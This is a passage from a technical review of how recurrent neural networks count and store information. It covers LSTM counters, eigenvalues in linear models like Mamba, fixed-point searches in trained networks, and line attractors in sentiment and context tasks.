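with a forget gate f, an input gate i and a new value v from a tanh. Saturation turns both gates into 0 or 1 and v into −1 or 1. The cell can then keep its value, reset it, add 1 or subtract 1. After n symbols, it can hold any whole number from −n to n, so a network with k cells has a number of possible states that grows at most in proportion to nᵏ. This is enough for aⁿbⁿ, where each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1. It is not enough for a binary string followed by a marker and the string's reversal. That language requires 2ⁿ different memories for strings of length n, and 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

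An LSTM's gates can also depend on the count. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) notes that a saturated LSTM can test whether a counter is at most 5, for example, while a classical counter machine can only test whether it is 0. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) compares the LSTM with the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols. The task is to count up for each a and then down for each b, stopping at 0. The LSTM can do this by closing its input gate when the count reaches 0. The QRNN's state can't represent the result, because its gates have no access to the count. A stronger output layer partly makes up for this. To recognize aⁿbⁿ, the QRNN needs two output layers and the LSTM needs one.

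### How well the idealization fits

Merrill and colleagues report that the saturated theory correctly predicted which formal languages their trained networks could learn. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) cites supporting evidence from ordinary text, where the gates of LSTM language models were found to cluster tightly around discrete values. But in Merrill's 2019 experiments, some networks learned solutions that saturation would destroy. Adding noise during training seemed to make such solutions harder to learn.

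The spiraling counter is one of them. The unit with self-weight −6 and bias −0.83, whose oscillations shrink during the a's, becomes a switch that is always off, so the count disappears at the first step. Saturation therefore explains why this solution is fragile, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that simple recurrent networks can't learn to count.

Saturation can also add abilities to a particular network. A logistic unit with self-weight 3 and bias −1.5 is a contraction, so it forgets its starting value. Its saturated version is a switch that stays on if it is on and off if it is off, so it stores a bit forever. This memory appears at a bifurcation, which the unit passes when its weight and bias are multiplied by anything above 4/3. The saturated theory describes what an architecture can do stably with suitable weights, so its predictions for a trained network need checking against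 that network's own dynamics.

### Counting with an LSTM cell

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav made the same distinction between architectures for finite-precision networks that take one step per symbol. An LSTM cell can count as long as its gates are fully open or closed, so the solution is fairly easy to reach and maintain. ReLU units can count too, with one unit for the increases and another for the decreases, though such networks are hard to train. Units with squashing activations have to fit every count into a fixed range. A GRU can shrink a value by a constant factor at each a, but its gate cannot enlarge it by the same factor at each b.

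To see what networks learn in training, Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit LSTMs and GRUs on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 100 and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ up to n = 50. They tested each network on 1,000 random strings in which the letter counts were equal or nearly equal.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ: range | correct up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many once n exceeds 38 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: range | correct up to n = 100 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |
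| aⁿbⁿ: random strings correct | 100% | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: random strings correct | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Plots by Weiss and colleagues show one LSTM cell rising and falling with the count for aⁿbⁿ, and two cells doing so for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The GRU's activations show no clear counter. Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already reported in 2001 that LSTMs can learn to recognize aⁿbⁿ.

The LSTM's counter eventually fails because training does not saturate the gates completely. A cell might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b. After n a's and n b's, it would end at 0.01n instead of 0, and if the decision line is half a count away, it would fail at about n = 50. By the same estimate, counting up to n = 256 requires the two steps to match within about 0.002.

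Random noise disturbs an LSTM cell's count much less than a spiraling counter's. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per step adds up to about 0.023 over 512 steps, because the cell does not magnify earlier errors. Neighboring counts stay about 1 apart because the cell's value can grow as large as necessary. Maass and Orponen's theorem does not apply to the LSTM for the same reason, since it requires a bounded state. In 32-bit floating point, a cell that adds exactly 1 can count to 16,777,216 before rounding stops it, while Siegelmann and Sontag's stack can hold twelve symbols.

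The LSTM's output squashes the count again. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) points out that a saturated output keeps the gates steady while the network counts but gives the classifier little information. For example, tanh(5) and tanh(6) differ by less than 0.0001. Saturation isn't a problem at the end of aⁿbⁿ, where the count is near 0 and tanh is steep, but it makes two large counts hard to compare.

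### Negative eigenvalues in linear models

The affine models now used for language, such as Mamba, resemble the QRNN more than the LSTM because the matrix that multiplies the state depends on the input but not on the old state. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that circuits of fixed depth can compute everything that several such models, including Mamba, can compute, if the models' precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Such circuits cannot track the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements, assuming, as complexity theorists generally do, that they are weaker than circuits of logarithmic depth. A simple recurrent network can track the order by implementing a finite automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order.

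Parity is a simpler task, but Mamba's original form fails at it for a different reason. Each component of Mamba's state follows a rule of the form

x′ = ax + b

with a between 0 and 1. On a string of 1s, the same a and b apply at every step, so x moves steadily in one direction towards a limit or, if a = 1, keeps growing or shrinking. With finite precision, it eventually stops changing or runs out of range, and the answer can no longer alternate. The remedy is to let a be negative. With a = −1 and b = 0 for the symbol 1, and a = 1 and b = 0 for the symbol 0, the sign of x gives the parity.

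In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi and colleagues (2025) proved that a finite-precision linear recurrent model with any fixed number of layers can solve parity at every length only if some transition matrix has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. Extending the allowed eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] enabled Mamba and a related model, DeltaNet, to learn parity.

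Pollack's parity network bifurcated at a slope of a = −1, but a linear model must stay at exactly that slope to preserve its stored value. At a = −0.99, the value shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after a hundred 1s and to 0.004 percent after a thousand. If a is below −1, the value grows without limit. In a nonlinear network, the sigmoid's curvature stops this growth and creates a stable cycle.

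Counting modulo 3 requires a map with complex eigenvalues, such as a rotation by 120 degrees, which takes the state through a cycle of three values. Repeating a map with only real eigenvalues can at most make the state alternate between two values by changing its sign. Models such as DeltaProduct apply several simple matrices for each symbol, so they can build a rotation from two reflections. Mamba-3 (2026) uses rotations directly. The right eigenvalues make a solution possible, but training can still fail to find it. Chung and colleagues measured such length failures in these models.

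## Finding and linearizing the fixed points of a trained network

Researchers who analyzed counting networks studied networks of two to five units. They could plot the states, see where repeated symbols led, and linearize the map at the fixed points they found. This approach does not work for large networks. Blair and Pollack's finest lattice covered two units with 250,000 points, but a lattice for 1,000 units would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points even with only two values per unit. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) instead searched for fixed points numerically. They hypothesized that the fixed points near a network's usual path, together with the linearized motion around them, reveal how the network does its task.

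Their networks run in continuous time, so an equation gives the rate at which the state x changes under the input u:

dx/dt = F(x, u)

At a fixed point, F is zero. A small displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian changes like e^(λt), so it grows if the real part of the eigenvalue λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. If λ has an imaginary part, the state circles the fixed point at that many radians per unit of time. For networks that update in discrete steps, the change in one step takes the place of F, and growth or shrinkage depends on whether the magnitude of each eigenvalue of the map's Jacobian is above or below 1.

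### The search

A simulation run for long enough usually ends at an attractor, and one run backwards can end at a repeller. Neither finds saddle points, because the state leaves a saddle along some direction whichever way time runs. Sussillo and Barak therefore minimized the function

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at fixed points of every kind and positive everywhere else. The full procedure is:

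1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Choose a constant input. This is usually zero if the inputs are brief pulses, or the actual value if a steady input tells the network what to do.
3. Start from one of the recorded states and move downhill on q until q stops falling or drops below a chosen threshold. Repeat this from many recorded states.
4. Merge results that coincide. Where q is zero up to rounding error, the result is a fixed point. Where q is small but not zero, it is a slow point.
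5. Calculate the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
6. Find the two or three directions along which the recorded states vary most (their principal components). Plot the points, the unstable directions and some of the network's paths in this smaller space.

A 2026 survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), still describes the search with the same function q.

### A unit that loses its fixed point

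The search is easy to follow in a single unit with the equation

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x) + b

where b is a constant input. The table lists the points where q has a minimum for two values of b. The slope is the derivative of the right-hand side, which for one unit is the only eigenvalue.

| b | x | Slope | q | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.83 | 0 | attractor |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | repeller |
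| 0 | 0.96 | −0.83 | 0 | attractor |
| −0.28 | −1.27 | −0.95 | 0 | attractor |
| −0.28 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.00009 | slow point |

Moving downhill on q can lead to a different fixed point than running the network. At b = 0, a unit that starts at 0.3 rises to the attractor at 0.96, but a downhill search from the same point reaches the repeller at 0.

As b falls, the repeller and the upper attractor approach each other, and at about −0.266 they meet and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. At b = −0.28, only the fixed point at −1.27 remains, so every state eventually goes there. But the unit slows to a speed of 0.014 as it passes 0.44. It takes about 20 units of time to get from 0.96 to 0, more than half of them within 0.1 of this slow point. At b = −0.5, the same trip takes about 3 units of time. A list of fixed points would omit the slow point, even though it largely determines the unit's behavior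 during the longer trip at b = −0.28.

The slope at the slow point must be zero. The gradient of q is the transposed Jacobian times F, and it is zero at every local minimum of q. If the minimum is not a fixed point, F is not zero there, so the Jacobian must have an eigenvalue of exactly 0, and the linear part of the motion vanishes in the corresponding direction.

Linearization around a slow point x* is useful only for a limited range of displacements. Near x*, the rate of change is the sum of a constant F(x*), a linear term that grows with the displacement, and higher-order terms. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than the other two parts, so the displacement must be large enough for the linear term to exceed the constant but small enough for it to exceed the higher-order terms. At a fixed point the constant is zero, so the displacement has no lower limit.

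Their two-unit example is

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a = 0.3 this system has no fixed point, but q has a minimum at (0.5, 0.65). The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2 (the article mistakenly gives −√2 for the second). Along the eigenvector for −2, (1, −1), the linear term dominates for displacements between about 0.11 and 4, so these die out quickly. Along the other eigenvector, (1, 1), there is no linear term and the state drifts slowly, so many different paths merge into one near the slow point.

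### Eight memories and the saddles between them

Sussillo and Barak's first large network had 1,000 units and was trained to store three bits. Each of its three inputs was usually 0, with occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network needed to be able to store any of eight combinations of signs. Training adjusted only the output weights, but this also changed the network's dynamics because the outputs fed back into it.

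The search started from 600 states recorded while single bits were changing, and it found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddle points with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Each of these saddles draws in states from a large part of the state space and sends them to one of two attractors, depending on which side of the saddle they pass.

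To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the input pulse from 0 to 1 for one change of memory, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle before it fell back, until a strong enough pulse carried it over to the new memory. The saddle therefore explains what happens after a half-strength pulse. An eight-state automaton would describe the same memories and the effect of a full pulse, but its transition table has no entry for a half-strength one.

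If the memories are drawn as the corners of a cube, each single-bit change runs along one of its 12 edges. The network had more than 12 saddles, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Networks designed to store eight patterns don't have such redundant saddles.

### Sine waves around an unstable point

Fixed points were less obviously useful for explaining a network that never comes to rest. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit of time, with a constant input that specified the frequency. The search for fixed points had to include that input, because each value gives the network a different set of them.

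For each of the 51 frequencies, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traced. For the four slowest waves, it also found one outside the loop. Each central point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones with a pair of complex eigenvalues, so nearby states spiraled outward in a plane. The imaginary part of those eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in every case.

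The loops were far enough from the fixed points that linearization might have failed, but along all 51 loops the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term. The linear part explains the wave's frequency but not its size, because a purely linear spiral would grow forever.

### A plane of slow points

The third network, with 100 units, received a pulse of random size every 5 to 30 units of time and had to output the average size of the last two pulses, which required storing two continuous values. A designer might use a plane attractor, the two-dimensional version of a line attractor, in which every point is a fixed point and each coordinate stores one value.

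Training produced an approximation of this. The search found only two fixed points, along with a curved sheet of slow points. At each slow point, two eigenvalues were close to 0, and perturbations along the other 98 directions decayed quickly. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network from these slow points for 1,000 units of time, the state visibly drifted along the sheet. A normal trial lasted about 30 units, too short for the drift to matter.

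They also replaced the network with a series of linear systems. At each moment, the simulation used the Jacobian at the slow point closest to the state, out of 2,000 such points. After a new pulse, the linear version stored the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067. It moved the previous value into its new place less accurately, with an error of 0.074.

Finally, they added random noise to the network's recurrent weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 made the output drift, raised q at all the slow points, and moved one fixed point off the sheet. But the sheet was still recognizable, and the average squared error stayed below 0.01. The analysis therefore does not depend on finely tuned weights, at least in this network.

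### Where to start and when to stop

The search is not guaranteed to find every fixed point, because each run only goes downhill from where it starts. Sussillo and Barak therefore started from states that the network visits, since a fixed point far from all of them is unlikely to matter for the task. This is reasonable for explaining normal behavior, but it can miss fixed points that would matter after an unusual input.

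Researchers differ widely in how many starting states they use. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each of two rhythms: the network's average state and five copies with small random changes. Six nearly identical starts can locate a fixed point close to the average state, but they give little information about the rest of the state space.

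The analyst also has to choose a threshold for q, and the threshold makes sense only in relation to the length of the task and the distances between the states that the network has to keep apart. The state moves at a speed of √(2q), so a point with q = 10⁻⁴ moves at 0.014 per unit of time. Over a trial of 30 units, it would travel 0.42 if the speed stayed the same. At q = 10⁻¹⁰, it would travel only 0.0004.

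A very strict threshold can also cause problems. For the moving average, Sussillo and Barak compromised on points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰ for their linear version, because stricter thresholds gave better linear systems but left parts of the sheet uncovered. They also admitted that their two "fixed points" on the sheet, with q around 10⁻²¹, might have been slow points, which no experiment on the network could have distinguished from true fixed points.

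Practice still varies. *JEDI* (2026) used a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranked about 1,000 points from each memory period by speed and used the 100 slowest for its eigenvalue analysis. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026), the search stopped at 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ when run without noise and at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ when it included the shifts that noise causes in the fixed points. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some researchers leave out the factor of ½ and some measure the change in one step instead of the rate of change.

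*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* gives a criterion that depends less on such conventions. A point qualifies if the network's own movement from it in one step is much smaller than the linear effect of a typical displacement, even if q has no minimum there. Another useful check is to repeat the search with several thresholds and see whether the results change.

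Much of this work now relies on shared software. In 2018, Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that uses automatic differentiation to find and characterize fixed points. *JEDI* used a modified version of it.

### Inputs that never stay constant

Holding the input constant works well for a memory task, where the network spends most of its time between pulses. It works much less well for a network that processes text, because each input has its own fixed points, and if the input changes at every step, the state may never get close to any of them. Sussillo and Barak left this case to future work.

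*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies a case where the fixed point moves at every step. The Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier, repeatedly updates its state while processing a single picture. The state is driven by a signal that also changes with each update. The study held this signal constant at its value for each update and found the corresponding fixed point. All these points attracted nearby states, and the largest eigenvalue typically had a magnitude of 0.15, so disturbances should soon die out.

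The state followed the path of the moving fixed point, one update behind. The gap between them was typically 1.01 times as long as the fixed point's latest move and pointed almost exactly back along it. Fixed points can therefore explain a network that never reaches them, if it approaches them quickly enough. An untrained version had an even smaller typical eigenvalue, 0.05, so training did not create the attraction. This is another reason to use the untrained network as a baseline.

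A more general theory replaces fixed points with pullback attractors. A pullback attractor is the set of states the network could be in now if it had been reading a given input sequence since the infinitely distant past, whatever state it started from. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives an upper bound on the dimension of such sets when the possible input sequences form a finite-dimensional space. It also proves, under some further conditions, that if the inputs can vary freely within some open range, the set for all input sequences together has positive volume in the state space, so no short list of points can describe everywhere the state might go.

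### How far the linear picture reaches

Linearization is accurate only close to a fixed point, as the single logistic unit showed. The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies it by guaranteeing that, close to a hyperbolic fixed point, the true motion has the same qualitative form as the linear one. A fixed point is hyperbolic if none of its eigenvalues is exactly on the border between growth and decay. The points in a perfect line or plane attractor do have such eigenvalues, so the theorem doesn't cover one of the structures that researchers most often look for. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this gap but say it hasn't seemed to be a major problem in practice.

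They were more concerned about two practical difficulties. The search produces a list of fixed points but doesn't determine which one to use for a given state, so researchers usually take the nearest. Also, when a linearized model runs on its own predictions for many steps, errors build up until its path diverges from the network's. Earlier work had therefore predicted only one step at a time, starting each prediction from the network's true state.

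One method trains the network together with its own linear approximation. A small additional network takes the current state and outputs a candidate point, and a linear model uses the main network's Jacobian at that point to calculate the next state. Training penalizes candidate points that are not fixed or nearly fixed, as well as differences between the linear model's states and the main network's. On a three-bit memory task with 100 gated recurrent units (GRUs), the linear model could run through entire trials on its own. Its average error was much lower than that of the standard method, even though the standard method predicted only one step at a time.

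Ordinary training usually produces stable memories with saddles between them. After joint training, however, the eight memories were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and the points between them were marginally stable too. This also happened when joint training started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. Analyzing a jointly trained network can therefore give a misleading account of what ordinary training produces. In a second task, in which the network had to add up one of two inputs, joint training left the fixed points much the same.

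### Exact searches in piecewise-linear networks

Networks of ReLU units allow a different kind of search, because they are exactly linear within each region of state space. Consider one unit with the map

z′ = 0.5z − max(z, 0) + 1

When z is negative, the map is 0.5z + 1, and its fixed point is 2. Since 2 is not negative, it lies outside this region, and Eisenmann and colleagues call such a solution virtual. When z is positive, the map is 1 − 0.5z, and its fixed point is 2/3, which does lie in the region. The unit therefore has exactly one fixed point, at 2/3, and finding it requires no choice of threshold.

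With M units there are 2ᴹ combinations of signs, too many to try one by one in a large network. SCYFI, a 2023 algorithm by Eisenmann and colleagues, starts from a random combination and solves the linear equations. If the solution is virtual, it uses that solution's signs as its next guess, as the example moved from negative to positive. It restarts from new random combinations to look for more fixed points. The same idea works for cycles of k states, for which an exhaustive search would involve about 2ᴹᵏ combinations.

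To see how the search scales, they built networks with a known fixed point and counted the regions SCYFI visited before finding it. For realistic eigenvalues, the count grew polynomially with the number of units, or more slowly. But they could prove fast convergence only under special conditions on the weights, and a finite number of restarts can still miss fixed points or cycles. Their network trained on a neuron's voltage has about a million linear regions, and in it SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 states that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. Minimizing q for a single step would not find this cycle, because none of its states is a fixed point.

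A complete search for fixed points is practical in some networks, such as low-rank ones, whose recurrent weight matrix can move the state in only a few independent directions. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that the number of linear systems to solve in such a network grows only as Nᴿ, for N units and rank R. With 100 ReLU units and rank 2, all the fixed points lie in one plane, and each unit switches on or off along a line in that plane. The 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with its own linear system, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ on/off combinations of the units.

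*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts SCYFI to networks that run in continuous time. The equations within each region have an exact solution, so the method can also locate limit cycles exactly, including unstable ones.

### Finding the borders between attractors

The size of the disturbance a memory can withstand depends on the border of its basin of attraction, the set of states that end up at the memory's attractor. Even a complete list of fixed points doesn't show where this whole border lies. A saddle lies on the border, and its eigenvectors give the border's direction nearby, but the border can bend further away.

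In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025), Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues trace the border outward from a saddle. Within the saddle's linear region, the stable eigenvectors give the border exactly. The algorithm picks points on this piece, runs the network backwards from them until they enter neighboring regions, and fits a flat or curved piece through them there. It then repeats the process from the new pieces. Running the network backwards requires each state to have only one possible predecessor, so they added a training penalty that encourages this.

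They applied the method to a 25-unit network trained on recordings from a neuron in the cortex. The network had a stable fixed point for the resting cell and a cycle of 38 states for spiking. The resting state was 1.2 from the border between the two, and the lowest point of the cycle was at least 2.3 from it, so moving the network out of rest took a smaller disturbance than stopping the spiking from that point. The method can't build the border piece by piece if chaos folds it into a fractal, and it misses any border whose saddle the earlier search did not find.

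Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, wanted a function that does for borders what q does for fixed points. They train a separate neural network to compute a function ψ that satisfies

dψ/dt = λψ

along every path of the system, with λ positive. If ψ starts at zero it stays at zero, and otherwise it grows exponentially as the state heads for an attractor. For the equation dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1, a solution with λ = 1 is

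ψ(x) = x / √|1 − x²|

It is zero only at x = 0, the border between the two basins.

The equation also has useless solutions, including one that is zero everywhere and others that are zero throughout a whole basin. Dabholkar and Barak add terms to the training error to discourage these. When there are several attractors, a single ψ may capture only some of the borders between basins, so they train several and combine them.

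They tested the method on a 64-unit network that stores one bit. They drew many curved paths from one memory to the other and ran the network from 100 points on each path to find where the path crossed the border. The zeros of ψ were close to these crossings. They could also use ψ to find a small push that would flip the bit, shorter than one aimed directly at the other memory.

Another test had no fixed points. The state circled at constant speed and settled at a radius of either 1 or 3. Minimizing q does not help there, but ψ correctly placed the border at radius 2. Dabholkar and Barak do not guarantee that a small training error means an accurate border. Like the search for fixed points, their method requires knowing how the system moves from every state, which is possible for an artificial network but not for a brain known only from recordings.

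## Structures found in trained networks by linearization

Researchers need evidence beyond the search for fixed points to claim that those points explain how a network does its task. Often they show that the network's usual paths fit the fixed-point structure. Sometimes they also change the state, weights or units and check whether the behavior changes as predicted. Interventions are stronger evidence, because a network can have a line of slow points among its states without depending on it.

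### A line attractor for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that their best networks classified correctly. The update gate network is a simpler gated design than the LSTM or GRU, and the bag-of-words model adds up one fixed weight per word, ignoring word order.

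| Dataset | Bag of words | Simple recurrent | Update gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (500,000 reviews) | 93.4 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB (50,000 film reviews) | 88.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (11,855 sentences) | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 80.1 |

The main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. With the input held at zero, the search found about 500 nearly fixed points along a curve. The curve's main direction matched the output weights, so each position on the curve corresponds to a prediction.

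The eigenvalues show how long the network retains a displacement. With eigenvalue λ, a displacement shrinks to 37 percent of its size in 1/|ln|λ|| words. At the points on the curve, this decay took about 100 words along the second and third slowest directions and about 1,000 along the slowest, which therefore has an eigenvalue of about 0.999. After about 175 words, the length of an average Yelp review, 84 percent of a displacement remains along the slowest direction and 17 percent along the next two, so the curve is an approximate line attractor.

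A word x first displaces the state by Jx, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. The lasting part of this displacement is approximately

(ℓ · Jx) r

Here r is the eigenvector for the slowest eigenvalue, and it pointed along the curve. The matching left eigenvector, ℓ, is a set of weights that measures how much of any displacement will last. ℓ · Jx was large in magnitude for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral ones. The network therefore mostly adds up the scores of individual words, as a bag-of-words model does.

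The linear model predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 percent of the state's total size, which may be more than the state moves in one step. When the linear model ran through whole reviews on its own predictions, it classified them much worse than the LSTM did. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, so the poor result came from errors in the approximation, not from linearity.

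Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a similar line in nearly all the other combinations of network and dataset. One exception was the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. All this evidence comes from plots and measured alignments, and they did not alter the network's state to see whether its prediction changed accordingly.

### Negation and emphasis

The linear bag-of-words model adds up the effects of individual words, so "not" cannot change the effect of "good". The gated networks clearly outperformed it on Yelp, which suggests that they used word order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* confirmed this for the GRU, whose accuracy fell by about 4 percent when the words in each test review were shuffled.

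The study first trained a network on an artificial language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the values of the next four. These modifiers pushed the state off the line attractor, and it stayed off for one step after the doubling word and four steps after the reversing word. While the state was off the line, J was different, so the same word had a different effect on the prediction.

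To find modifiers in real reviews, the study measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J. The words that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the sideways displacements. The displacements faded over a few words, with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other.

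An intervention supports this account. When the researchers removed the state's component along the three main modifier directions at every step, the GRU still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". Its accuracy fell about as much as it had when the words were shuffled. Removing three random directions had almost no effect.

The GRU also gave extra weight to the first words of a review because its starting state lay off the line, where it acted like an intensifier. Removing the starting state's component in the modifier plane caused 68 more errors on the test set, while removing its component in a random plane caused no additional errors.

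As a further check, the researchers added these effects to a bag-of-words model, using 400 modifier words whose influence decayed over time. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.6 to 95.6 percent, closing 90 percent of the gap to the GRU. The simple recurrent network had no clear modifier directions and treated "not awesome" much like "awesome". The researchers suspect that the obstacle is training, since such a network could in principle use the same mechanism.

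*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which networks that sort text into N categories have attractors that form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions. The simplex is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

### Selecting an input by context

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, had already used a line attractor to explain how a network can ignore one of its inputs. They trained two monkeys to report either the main direction or the main color of moving dots, depending on a cue. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex showed that motion signals arrived there even when the monkeys had to ignore them. The same was true of color signals in one monkey, but the other monkey's color signals were ambiguous.

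The researchers then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and color inputs and a constant input indicating the context, and had to output +1 or −1. For each context, the search found a line of nearly fixed points with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. A brief motion pulse initially pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts, but the state then settled back onto the line differently in each.

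A system with two variables shows how this works. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it:

dx/dt = cy
dy/dt = −y

Every state with y = 0 is a fixed point. Let c be 0.5 in the motion context and −0.5 in the color context. Suppose a motion pulse moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and a color pulse moves it to (0.5, −1). As y decays to zero, x changes by c times the starting value of y.

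| Pulse | x right after the pulse | Final x, motion context | Final x, color context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Color | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The final position is x + cy, where x and y are the values right after the pulse. The weights (1, c) are the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. In this example, the context changes the selection vector but leaves the line where it is. In the trained network, the context also moved the line to another part of the state space, but the line's direction stayed about the same.

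Mante and colleagues tested the mechanism by applying pulses to the full nonlinear network at its fixed points, and the linear model closely matched the responses. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the network, but the evidence for it in the monkeys is weaker because it rests on a resemblance between the network's average paths and the recordings. The resemblance was also imperfect, since the motion and color signals faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared but persisted in the network.

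Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted linear models directly to the monkeys' recordings. Models in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics, as in the trained network, fit as well as models in which it slightly changed the inputs. The recordings alone therefore cannot show which mechanism the monkeys used.

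Training conditions can also change what a network learns. When Mante and colleagues trained the same architecture only on strong signals without internal noise, it did not need to add up evidence for long, and it developed a saddle point between two attractors instead of a line attractor. Another version, which learned to drift towards one choice over time, had a single attractor in each context and a curve of slow points leading to it. All three networks still selected their inputs in the same way, through a selection vector that depended on the context.

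### Dynamical parts shared between tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction, remembers it during a delay and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input line indicates the current task. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each phase of a trial, so each phase has its own fixed points. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which reuses the 15 tasks, gives this as the reason fixed-point analysis suits them.

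The networks stored a direction using a ring attractor, a closed loop of nearly fixed points with one for each direction. During the delay, the ring was oriented so that the output weights did not read from it. When the signal to respond came, the ring rotated so that they did.

To test whether two tasks used the same structure, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task input from one task's value to the other's and searched for fixed points at each stage. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly and its stability did not change. Two categorization tasks shared both stable and unstable points. A task with a delayed response in the opposite direction did not share the relevant point with a task with an immediate response in the same direction, because the point jumped. A different path between the two inputs might have avoided the jump, so the method gives better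 evidence that tasks share a structure than that they don't.

Driscoll and colleagues then silenced groups of units that were active in the same phases. Silencing the group associated with delayed responses impaired only tasks that involved them, and the ring no longer rotated fully towards the output. These interventions link parts of the network to specific computations, though the division into groups was partly arbitrary. In networks of tanh units, similar tasks also shared activity patterns, but the patterns did not correspond to separate groups of units.

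In a third test, they trained networks on other tasks, but not on remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. They then froze all the existing weights and trained only a new input line for that task. The networks learned it quickly, even if they had previously trained on just two tasks, one with opposite responses and one with memory. Learning was much slower or failed if none of the earlier tasks required an opposite response.

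Some of the slower networks eventually learned the task by forming a new fixed point, even though only the weights of the new input line could change. Learning the task therefore does not prove that a network reused an old structure. Better evidence is that learning was faster and the fixed points moved smoothly between the old tasks and the new one. Very large networks without noise also shared structures between tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

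### What thousands of networks have in common

Different random starting weights or a different architecture might have produced other mechanisms. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested this by training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. Two were the three-bit memory and sine-wave tasks that Sussillo and Barak had used, and the third was a version of the context task. The networks covered the same four architectures as the sentiment study, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random seeds.

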